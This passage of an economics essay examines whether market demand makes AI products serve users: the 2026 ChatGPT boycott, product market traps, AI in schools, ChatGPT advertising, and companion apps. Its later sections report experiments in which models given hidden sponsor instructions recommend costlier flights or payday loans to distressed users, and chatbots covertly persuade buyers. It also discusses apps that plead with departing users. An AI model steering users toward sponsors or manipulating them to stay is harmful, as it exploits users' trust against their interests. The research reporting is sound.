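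### The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

Customers can express their values as citizens by boycotting a company. On February 27, 2026, Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon after refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use. It had objected to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the deal was worth up to $200 million. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

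App-tracking companies measured a sharp reaction. According to Sensor Tower figures in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026), Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's mobile app nearly four times as often on Saturday as on Friday. Their downloads of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, rose by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% on Saturday, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. That day, Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*.

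These increases are less striking when compared with ChatGPT's size. Its US downloads rose by 14% on Friday, then fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, leaving them about 6% below Thursday's level. QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million participants, but FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its weekly users.

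These figures cover only a few days, so they don't show how long the boycott lasted. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. ChatGPT gained both weekly and paying users over the rest of the year, so the boycott didn't stop its growth, though it may have slowed it.

The boycott is also weak evidence that customers can steer a company's conduct. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms before the surge in downloads, so customers rewarded its decision but didn't cause it. OpenAI had to weigh the boycott against a large contract. A $20 subscription brings in $240 a year, so about 830,000 subscribers would have had to cancel for a year to cost the company $200 million. Download figures can't show how many did, or whether the cancellations influenced OpenAI's terms with the military.

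Still, the boycott had some advantages over ordinary exit. The campaign publicized why people were leaving, so OpenAI didn't have to guess. People could also join easily because a comparable assistant was available for free. If the best alternative had been much worse or its maker had signed a similar contract, far fewer would probably have switched. People abroad whom the military's use of AI might affect had no influence on the outcome unless they were also customers.

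### Products that people use but wish nobody had

Leaving can also be hard because everyone else stays. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* discusses a 2006 book by Tom Slee on how free choices can add up to a result nobody wants. In one of Slee's examples, a man falls down a well and his friend offers to throw him a rope for a million dollars. The man accepts, which shows that he prefers paying to dying, but not that he is glad to face the choice.

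*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in social media. It defines a *product market trap* as a situation in which people use a product but would be better off if nobody did. Suppose two classmates are each deciding whether to use a free app. The table gives the value to one of them, and the other is in the same position.

| | Classmate uses the app | Classmate doesn't |
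|---|---|---|
| She uses the app | −2 | 1 |
| She doesn't | −5 | 0 |

A student is better off using the app whatever her classmate does, because being left out is worse than scrolling. The same is true for her classmate, so both use it and each ends up at −2, although each would get 0 if neither used it. The usual measure of a product's value to someone compares having it with being the only one to give it up. She would get −5 if she alone gave up the app, so this measure values it at −2 − (−5) = 3. That makes the app look like a success, even though she is 2 worse off than she would be in a world without it.

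The experiment measured both values among American college students, more than 1,000 in total. Bursztyn and colleagues first asked users of TikTok or Instagram how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks. They then asked for the amount if the researchers also asked all other participating students at their university to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone taking part to deactivate together. Some of the choices could take effect for real money, so students had a reason to answer honestly. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report the averages for users:

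| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on the app's existence. Most non-users in the study would also have paid to have everyone quit. Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave Bursztyn and colleagues for staying on a platform they wished didn't exist. It was the main reason for 76% of such users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok.

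Only 5% of students preferred a world without map apps, so they didn't simply dislike phones or technology companies. But the measured size of the trap depends on how researchers ask about it. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, compared with 60% in the money-based test. The share for Instagram was 57%, higher than in the money-based test.

The result may be exaggerated, because users who refused to take part may have valued the apps more. In a 2023 version of the study, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues reported that only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

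A better rival app doesn't free people from such a trap, because they stay for the other users and not for the app's quality. A company can even gain users by making life worse for non-users. Bursztyn and colleagues note, for example, that TikTok hides comments from people without an account. Users need a way to leave together, which a market might supply. Some of the researchers have founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media at the same time, but they say it is an open question whether many people will adopt such services.

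### AI at school and at work

AI could create the same kind of trap in schools. The statistics student would be in that trap if she asked for finished answers only because she wanted to keep up with classmates who did the same.

In the main experiment of *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), 993 American parents of teenagers stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child. They answered for four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. On average, parents offered $1.83 more for each additional ten percentage points, so going from 20% to 80% raised the average offer by about $11, or more than 60%.

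All the parents read that AI improves students' writing while they use it. Half, chosen at random, also read about an experiment in which students with AI access later scored nearly 20% lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without AI. This information made parents much more pessimistic about AI's effect on their child's skills, but they were willing to pay about as much as before. However, it raised the share who would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI from 44% to 57%.

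Bursztyn and colleagues ran further experiments to check whether parents had offered more just because they took other families' use as a sign that AI was good. Telling parents that more teenagers used AI didn't significantly change how good they thought the product was, or how many wanted a ban. Some parents described the trap themselves, saying they let their teenager use AI to keep up with peers.

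This is fairly strong evidence that social pressure raises demand for AI in education, and some evidence of a trap. But most parents who hadn't read about the risks didn't want AI banned. Among those who wanted a ban but let their child use AI, only about 20% mentioned falling behind or similar pressures when asked why, although Bursztyn and colleagues consider this a lower bound. The question about a ban also had no money at stake, unlike the question for TikTok and Instagram users. A stronger test would be to ask parents how much they would pay to have every student in their child's school, including their own child, stop using AI.

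*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at a selective American college, found that students view AI's effect on their learning positively. The most common use, reported by 85% of AI users, was getting explanations of concepts. If students are right about the benefits, they aren't in a trap, and a ban would hurt them. But the survey also notes that students' choices are a poor guide to their welfare if they misjudge those benefits. A trap might also involve only some products. Bursztyn and colleagues cite evidence that AI tutors do little or no harm to later learning when they guide students through problems without giving them the answers. A school that adopted such a tutor for everyone could remove much of the pressure without banning AI.

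The evidence for a trap is weaker at work. Employees might use AI only because colleagues who use it look more productive, and everyone might end up with more work and no more pay. If the pressure to keep up were strong enough to trap people, few could do without AI, but opting out seems to be common for now. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries in which more than 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand. Another 33% hadn't used AI at all. Opting out may still hurt some of them later, when managers decide on promotions.

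Companies could also trap one another in a race to automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which this race leaves both workers and the firms' owners worse off. In the model, even a planner who cared nothing about workers would slow automation down. The model predicts that profits would shrink while firms laid off large numbers of people, which would distinguish the trap from ordinary competition. The paper suggests looking for this pattern in customer support, but the model isn't evidence that it is happening.

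## When someone other than the user pays

The argument that market demand steers AI products toward what users value assumes that the user is the paying customer. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and millions more use accounts that an employer bought. When a free user leaves, the company doesn't lose a subscription fee, only what someone else would have paid to reach that person. When someone else pays, demand steers the product toward what the payer values, which may differ from what the user values.

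### One company, two sets of customers

Economists call a market *two-sided* when a company serves two groups and at least one of them benefits from the other's presence. A newspaper sells stories to readers and the readers' attention to advertisers. In *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003), Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole showed that such a company has to decide both how much to charge overall and how to split the charges between the two sides, one of which often pays nothing.

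Suppose an assistant costs $1 a month per user to run, and advertisers pay $2 a month for each user they can reach. With 1,000 users who pay nothing, the company makes a profit of $1,000 a month. If it charged users $1 a month and 600 of them left, the other 400 would bring in $3 each and the profit would fall to $800, so the company does better by giving the assistant away.

A company funded by advertising still has to please its users, since advertisers won't pay to reach people who have left. But it can't charge users more for a better product, as a subscription company can. An improvement raises its revenue only if it attracts users, keeps them longer or makes them more likely to buy what the company advertises.

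In their 1998 paper on Google, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". A top result for "cellular phone" on their prototype was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They thought a search engine that took money from phone companies would struggle to justify that result to its advertisers. They also worried that the market would probably tolerate smaller biases, such as a slight boost for friendly companies, because even experts find search results hard to evaluate and users would be unlikely to notice.

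Google began selling advertisements two years later and went on to dominate search. Its success shows that people will use a search engine that carries advertisements, but it doesn't show whether the results are as good as they would have been without them.

### When a biased answer pays

A company that can earn commissions has to weigh them against the users it might lose. Let g be the commission it expects to gain from a biased answer, d the chance that the user detects the bias and leaves, and L the future profit it loses when a user leaves. The biased answer pays when:

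g > d × L

A travel assistant might be able to recommend either the hotel that suits the user best, which earns the company nothing, or a sponsored hotel, which earns it a $20 commission. If one user in five books the sponsored hotel, the company expects to gain $4 per user. If each user is worth $50 in future profit and 5% detect the bias and leave, it expects to lose $2.50 per user, so recommending the sponsored hotel is still profitable. It would stop being profitable if more than 8% left, or more than 1% if each user were a subscriber worth $400.

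This calculation does not include the harm to the user. The sponsored hotel could be $10 or $100 worse for the user, and the difference would affect the company only if it made the bias easier to detect.

Publicity can make bias more expensive. A million biased answers would bring in $4 million, and the 50,000 users who detected the bias would cost the company $2.5 million by leaving. But some of them would post screenshots, and if the scandal drove away another 100,000 users, the company would lose a further $5 million and end up $3.5 million worse off. A bias that only one user in a thousand detects is much safer for the company, because few people complain and none of them can easily prove the bias.

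An assistant can come to favor advertisers without anyone at the company deciding to mislead users. If engineers compared versions of an assistant partly by advertising revenue, they might keep one that mentions products slightly more often without reading the answers that brought in the extra revenue.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, under rules set out in its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear for adults on the Free plan and subscribers to Go, which costs $8 a month according to Fortune (2026), but not for people on the Plus, Pro, business and education plans. Each ad is labeled and appears below the answer. OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past responses to ads, so someone asking about recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. During the test, OpenAI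 kept ads away from topics such as health and politics, and from users it believed were under 18. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked an ad, but not what anyone wrote.

OpenAI's central promise is that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". Users who don't want ads can pay for Plus or Pro, or stay on the Free plan and accept fewer messages a day. The number who choose fewer messages would be a good measure of how much ads bother people, because those users give something up to avoid them. Go subscribers pay for their plan, yet advertisers also pay to reach them. OpenAI said it would always offer a plan without ads but left open the possibility of ads on other paid plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*.

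OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Reuters, confirms that ads still appeared only on the Free and Go plans.

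*ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) found ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses in June. Robinson works for a marketing company, which chose the 12 categories of prompts it reviewed, so the rate in ordinary use may differ.

dfewer, in *Advertising Will Change AI*, warns that the advertiser is a second customer and "the one with the real money". That isn't true of OpenAI yet. Its total revenue was about $50 billion a year by the autumn, so advertising supplied roughly 2% of it, and the company would be foolish to risk the other 98% for a few commissions.

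But the same figures imply that an individual free user is worth little to OpenAI. Spread over more than a billion weekly users, $1 billion comes to less than a dollar each per year. A free user who stayed for five years would bring in under $5, so the $4 gain from the biased hotel answer would outweigh the loss unless about 80% of users detected the bias and left. This understates their value, since some free users later subscribe and most countries had no ads in August. Still, OpenAI has much more to fear from a public scandal or from losing paying customers than from free users quietly leaving.

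OpenAI is also moving advertising closer to the conversation. In October it announced a test of picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). An ad that fills a wait gives the company a small reason not to shorten the wait. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, which are advertiser-sponsored AI agents that a user can talk to after clicking on an ad. OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026).

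### What rival companies promise

Other companies have made different choices about advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares those choices as of May 2026. Microsoft's Copilot, like ChatGPT, shows ads below the answer, and adds a sentence explaining how the ad relates to the conversation. Google shows ads above, below and, in some countries, within AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Google said in January that it had no current plans for ads in its separate Gemini app. It can wait because its search engine already earns a great deal from advertising.

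Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. Under the promise, users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers won't influence Claude's answers, and Claude won't bring up other companies' products unasked in return for payment. Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials promoting its ad-free stance, and they got a warmer reception than OpenAI's, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*.

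Competition should work well on the presence of ads, since users need no expertise to notice them. So far, it has preserved a free option without ads, Claude, but it hasn't stopped ads from spreading. ChatGPT has kept growing since OpenAI introduced them, though it might have grown faster without them. Forrester found that most of its panelists would put up with ads in exchange for free access, so OpenAI may be offering a trade people accept. OpenAI also reported in March that ads hadn't affected its measures of users' trust.

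Competition over whether advertisers influence the answers is much weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise that advertisers don't, and users who compare the two assistants have no good way to check either promise. Such promises are also easier to keep when they sacrifice little revenue. Anthropic sells heavily to businesses and programmers, so it gives up less by refusing ads than a company with a billion free users would. In 2024, Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a "last resort", but OpenAI was selling them less than two years later.

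### Whether people notice when an assistant is selling

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how much an assistant working for a sponsor can change people's choices. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books browsed a real catalogue and picked one book to receive. The researchers had secretly and randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

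The detection score in the table is the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. It is zero for participants who noticed no steering.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
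| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Listing sponsored books first barely changed what people chose, but a chatbot that argued for them nearly tripled the rate at which people chose them. The five models were about equally persuasive. Only 22% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any steering, and 15% noticed it when the chatbot hid its purpose.

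Labels did little to protect people. Participants who saw them had also read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, yet more than half still picked a sponsored book. The drop of about six percentage points was not statistically significant. American and European advertising rules rely heavily on disclosure, and this result suggests that disclosure works poorly when the advertising comes from a chatbot that can respond to people's objections.

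It is less clear how much the steering hurt people. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In the persuasion groups, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, from roughly a third. This comes close to testing what people prefer on reflection, and most people who had kept their book kept it again. But they were comparing the book with a dollar rather than with the book they would have found on their own. The researchers had also picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average. Real advertisers aren't a random sample, and the seller who can pay most for a recommendation may be the one with the highest markup.

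### Models that favor a sponsor

In the next set of experiments, the sponsored product was clearly worse for the user. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as a travel site's booking assistant. They told each model, in instructions the user couldn't see, that the site had sponsorship deals with certain airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable unsponsored one for $500 to $700.

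Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time, according to a summary by the marketing company Goodie. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. In another test, when the user asked to book the cheaper airline by name, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 94% of the time, according to FeedBagel's *Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Prioritize Ad Revenue Over User Welfare*.

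*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53%. In another test, the user described financial distress, and the instructions told the model to promote payday lenders, which offer short loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models promoted one in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted these cases by searching for keywords, which would also count a warning against such a loan. After reading 30 replies, they estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%.

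Users could easily protect themselves by first asking for a neutral table comparing the options, which cut sponsored recommendations to 1% for the open models and to zero for OpenAI's. When the table lists a $600 flight next to a $1,300 one, it is hard to justify recommending the second. But only a user who already suspects a problem would ask for a table, and it helps less when the options differ in ways that are hard to show in one.

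The models in these experiments were arguably serving their paying customer. When a travel site builds an assistant on an AI company's model, the site pays for every answer and the traveller pays the AI company nothing. Businesses want a model that follows their instructions, so competition for their business could make models *more* willing to favor a sponsor. The traveller's protection then depends on the limits the AI company sets for its business customers and on whether the traveller checks prices elsewhere.

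In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a milder kind of advertising, in which an ad is added but the answer stays the same. They inserted an ad into 258 conversations, placing it before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Human judges compared the versions in pairs on six questions, such as which ad was easier to notice and which version they preferred overall, and gave 18,576 judgments.

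The positions that made an ad more visible tended to be the ones people liked less, so advertisers' and users' interests conflicted even though the answer was the same. When an ad was labeled "Sponsored", people's preferences shifted toward putting it at the end. This suggests that users might object less to prominent ads if a company dropped the labels, and that a test of which version users like best could favor dropping them. But the judges were reading other people's conversations, and no version left the ad out, so the results don't measure how much users would prefer an answer without one.

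### What deployed products are known to do

None of these experiments shows that ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini sells its recommendations, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the models favor a sponsor. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented product in which advertisers bid to have content inserted into the answer itself.

The best outside evidence about ChatGPT comes from *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an audit by Emma Lurie and colleagues published in August 2026. According to *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), the audit found that ChatGPT shows ads below its response, separate from the text. OpenAI is therefore keeping the visible part of its promise. To check the rest, an auditor could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions for months and see whether a brand appears in more answers after it starts to advertise. Even then, an increase could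 also have come from improvements to the brand's website or products in the meantime.

ChatGPT's current ads most closely resemble the placement conditions in Salvi and colleagues' experiments, and those conditions had little effect on what people chose. Sponsored Agents are closer to the labeled chatbot that openly tried to persuade participants and succeeded with more than half of them. But people using a Sponsored Agent have clicked on an ad and know which company is behind the agent, whereas participants in the experiment were using what seemed to be a general shopping assistant.

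Advertising can also reach users through the outside tools that AI agents consult. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 public servers that provide these tools and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57% of them. But of the 6,499 ads they collected, only 9.3% carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and about two thirds of the links hid their destination. Most of the ads whose source they could trace came from the tools' own operators, for example through links that earn a commission. An agent that uses one of these tools to choose a blender may pass on a recommendation without the user or the AI company knowing that someone paid for it.

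### Employers and schools

An employer that buys an assistant for its staff has some advantages over an individual buyer. It can run trials, have lawyers read the contract and ask security experts to look for problems that no single worker could find. A vendor also has more reason to act on a complaint from a customer with 10,000 accounts than on one from a subscriber at home. OpenAI's business plans have no ads, so employees avoid that conflict of interest.

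An employer that buys an AI product and the employees who use it may want different things. A manager might want a record of every question staff ask, while a new employee might want to ask basic questions in private. An employee may also want to learn how to write a report when the employer wants it done by noon. When they disagree, the AI company has a commercial reason to side with the employer, because the employer decides whether to renew.

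The seller's income also responds slowly to what employees think. A company with 1,000 accounts at $30 each pays $30,000 a month whether 900 people use them or 90. Many workers often bypass their company's AI tools. Individuals who bypassed a product that often would probably cancel it if they were paying for it themselves, but an employer may not look at the usage figures until the contract comes up for renewal.

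Schools buy products for students who may not want them. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low report a randomized trial of Khan Academy, a non-profit learning website, combined with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The programme produced small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, and students seldom used the tutor. The trial shows that a school can provide a product that its users largely ignore, but it reveals little about how well the tutor teaches students who do use it.

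Low use doesn't prove the schools chose badly. The statistics student might ignore such a tutor at eleven at night, even if by the exam she would be glad to have used it. Because the school isn't doing the homework, it may be a better judge of what she would endorse on reflection than she is at that hour. But buying the tutor doesn't make her use it. A seller under pressure to raise usage could make the tutor give answers more freely, which would increase usage while students learned less.

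Schools have a big advantage as buyers because they can measure results. Few parents could tell whether a tutor had raised their child's mathematics score, but a group of schools can assign the product at random and compare test results, as this trial did. Paying sellers according to those results would give them a reason to build tutors that teach, while paying for each account encourages them to build tutors that appeal to the people who sign the contract.

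### The case for letting others pay

Third-party payment gives people access to products they wouldn't buy. Someone who values an assistant at $3 a month won't pay $8 for it. If the assistant is free and its ads bother that person as much as losing 50 cents a month would, they come out $2.50 a month ahead. OpenAI defends its ads by saying they help keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. The experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues on Facebook ads supports the general point, since people minded ads much less than they would have minded a fee. Employers and schools also extend access, for instance to a child whose parents can't afford a tutor.

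Ads can also be useful in themselves. A person planning a kitchen renovation may be happy to learn about a local carpenter whom ChatGPT would not otherwise have mentioned.

This defence is strong, but it justifies ads beside an answer much better than paid influence over the answer. Someone who gains $2.50 a month from free access loses the whole gain if one biased recommendation a year costs them $30. It's also unclear how much free access depends on ads. ChatGPT was free for more than three years before it carried ads, with investors and subscribers covering the cost, although investors won't do so forever. Giving away last year's quality also costs companies less as AI gets cheaper to run.

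The people who benefit most from free access are also the most exposed to advertising. Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the ChatGPT audit used 91 simulated accounts and found that those representing lower-income users were more likely to see ads. The sample is small, but the pricing also suggests this pattern, because users must pay for Plus or Pro to avoid ads without losing messages. If advertisers ever influenced the answers on the cheaper plans, this would affect the people least able to pay for better advice.

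## When the product shapes what users want

A product can change what its users want, including how much they want the product itself. The last premise of the argument for market steering is that this doesn't happen much, and that companies compete to satisfy wants users already have. If an AI companion creates the craving it relieves, strong demand for it is poor evidence that it serves its users well.

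### Galbraith and Hayek on where wants come from

The dependence effect comes from Galbraith's *The Affluent Society* (1998), the anniversary edition of a book from 1958. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Producing more goods is justified because people urgently want them.
2. A want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it.
3. In a rich society, many wants come from production. People want what they see their neighbours enjoying, and companies advertise.
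4. So for many goods, the fact that people want them doesn't justify producing more.

Galbraith imagined a man whom demons attack each morning with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. Everyone should applaud the effort to find the shirts. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and every new shirt stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons". Galbraith didn't mind wants with silly or even immoral origins, as long as the process of satisfying them didn't create them. He applied the argument only to a substantial part of production, because some wants, such as a hungry man's need for food, exist without anyone creating them.

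Hayek's 1961 reply, reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025), accepts that production creates wants but rejects the conclusion that those wants are therefore unimportant. He wrote that the only innate wants are probably food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest from each other. Nobody wanted novels before somebody had written one. Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen was not "original with myself", but he thought it absurd to call it unimportant for that reason. Schools deliberately give children a taste for literature, and even employ writers to do it.

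This seems to refute the argument as Galbraith stated it. If learned wants didn't count, a user's wish to write working code wouldn't count either, since she learned it from other people and from the tools.

But Hayek conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". He thought no producer could, because its rivals pull the same consumers in other directions, and even someone who heard from a single producer would soon be swayed more by the example of other consumers.

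Both reasons are weaker for an AI companion than for the breakfast cereals of Galbraith's day. A cereal advertisement lasted a minute and was the same for everybody, while a companion app can talk with one person for hours, in private, and adjust to her responses. The user's friends don't see the conversations, so they can't easily tell her when the conversations have become strange. Even if a company doesn't fully determine what its users want, it can still do them a good deal of harm.

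### When a learned want loses its authority

We need some way to distinguish a taste for Austen from a craving that a person has reason to resent. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster examined one kind of suspect want. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this an *adaptive preference*, because the fox's wants have shrunk to fit his options through a process he isn't aware of. The fox would want the grapes again if he could reach them. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and with learning. Someone who prefers the city after trying both city and country life has learned something, and will probably still prefer the city after moving back to the country.

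A lonely man who talks to an AI companion every evening might come to believe that human friends are more trouble than they're worth. If he would drop this opinion once a colleague invited him out, he held it only because friendship seemed out of reach, and his contentment with the app is weak evidence that it's what he values. Asking whether a preference would survive new options works less well for habits, which can persist even if the person never approved of them.

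Nobody is to blame for the change in what Elster's fox wants, so the charge against a seller needs an account of manipulation. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. By contrast, persuasion openly gives people reasons, and coercion openly takes away their acceptable options.

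A teacher who gets a bored student to enjoy statistics has changed what she wants, and meant to. But he does it in the open, and by showing her what is interesting about the subject, so she can judge for herself whether he is right. This isn't manipulation. (If he praised her only on days when she seemed insecure, to make her depend on his approval, it would be.)

An app that replies to a goodbye by pleading with the user to stay is harder to classify than it looks. It exploits her politeness and guilt, but hardly in secret, since she can read the plea. She may not realize, though, that the company earns more when she stays. If she understands what the app is doing and stays anyway because she feels bad, "pressure" may be a better word than "manipulation". Influence can be objectionable even when it is visible, so covertness can't be the only thing that matters.

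An assistant that remembers what comforts a user could use that memory to help her or to manipulate her. Suppose it has recorded that she calms down when it asks about her garden. If she knows it remembers this, can delete the memory, and is glad of the question after a bad day, the assistant is doing what a considerate friend does. If the company uses the same memory to bring up the garden whenever she opens the cancellation page, it is manipulating her. An auditor who looked only at what the assistant stores could not distinguish the two cases.

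The definition also requires intention, which is awkward for AI because a company that trains a model on users' reactions may get a manipulative product without anyone intending it. It seems reasonable to hold the company responsible at least once it knows about the behaviour and keeps it because the metrics are good.

So the dependence effect counts against a particular product only if the seller shaped the want in a way that got around the user's judgment, and the user would, on reflection, disown the want if she learned how it arose. A taste for Austen easily survives this test, and so do most of the wants that AI assistants have created.

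### Why competition might reward exploiting weakness

Hayek expected rival sellers to dilute each other's influence. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued that rivalry can also make things worse, because unused opportunities for profit don't last in a free market, and some of them involve exploiting people's weaknesses. They compared this to supermarket queues, where a much shorter queue doesn't last because shoppers join it. One of their examples is Cinnabon, a chain that sells very large, very sweet rolls where travellers can smell them. If its founders hadn't thought of it, somebody else would have sold something similar. Sellers needn't be wicked for this to happen, since if one declines the opportunity, another can take it.

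Competition could put pressure on a company that doesn't manipulate its users. Suppose one companion app lets users leave without protest and earns $11 in total from a typical user, while another pleads with them to stay and earns $13. Both find users by buying advertisements. The pleading app can afford to pay up to $13 for each new user, and if enough of its rivals also plead, they will bid the price of advertising above $11 per user. The first app then loses money on each user it recruits. It has to start pleading, find users who will pay extra for an app that doesn't, or close.

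The argument holds only if exploitation stays profitable after people react to it. If pleading annoyed enough users to cut the pleading app's earnings to $10, the same competition would drive out the pleading. Competition also fills profitable openings for helping people, including helping them with their own weaknesses, as nicotine gum and website blockers do. Akerlof and Shiller don't deny that markets do a great deal of good, but they argue that competition fills profitable openings whether those openings help people or exploit them.

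### The rational addict

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) challenges the idea that a habit-forming product exploits anybody. In a simplified version of their model, c is how much a person uses the product this month and S is the stock of habit that past use has built up. A share d of the stock fades each month:

Next month's S = (1 − d)S + c

A bigger stock of past use makes a given amount of use less satisfying (tolerance) and increases the gain from using more rather than less (reinforcement). The person knows all this in advance and chooses the plan they judge best for their whole life, which may well involve getting addicted.

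Suppose a month with an AI companion is worth 5 to a newcomer, and a month without it is worth 0. Once she has the habit, a month with it is worth only 2, but the month in which she quits would be worth −4. Her enjoyment has fallen from 5 to 2, yet the gap between using it and not using it has grown from 5 to 6. Over a year she is still 27 better off than if she had never started, so a person who foresaw all this would sign up.

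Suppose the app slowly crowds out her friends, so that each later month with it is worth −1 and the month of quitting −7. Staying is still better than quitting by 6, so a user who decides one month at a time will stay, and the company's usage records will look the same as before. But over the year she is 6 worse off than if she had never started. She would have kept away if she had foreseen this, but not if she had expected the first month's enjoyment to last.

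The rational addiction model has some support. Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman found in 1994 that people smoke less when cigarette prices are about to rise, as smokers who plan ahead should. But Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed in 2001 that smokers with a bias toward the present would do this too. A rational addict also has no use for limits on her consumption, because she is already consuming what she planned to. Yet when Allcott and colleagues let people limit their own use of social media, most set limits that restricted their use, which is hard to reconcile with the model, at least for phones.

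### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user tries to leave a conversation. In records from three chatbots, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, and the share passed half among some of the longest ones. When a user says goodbye, the company can tell that it is about to lose their attention.

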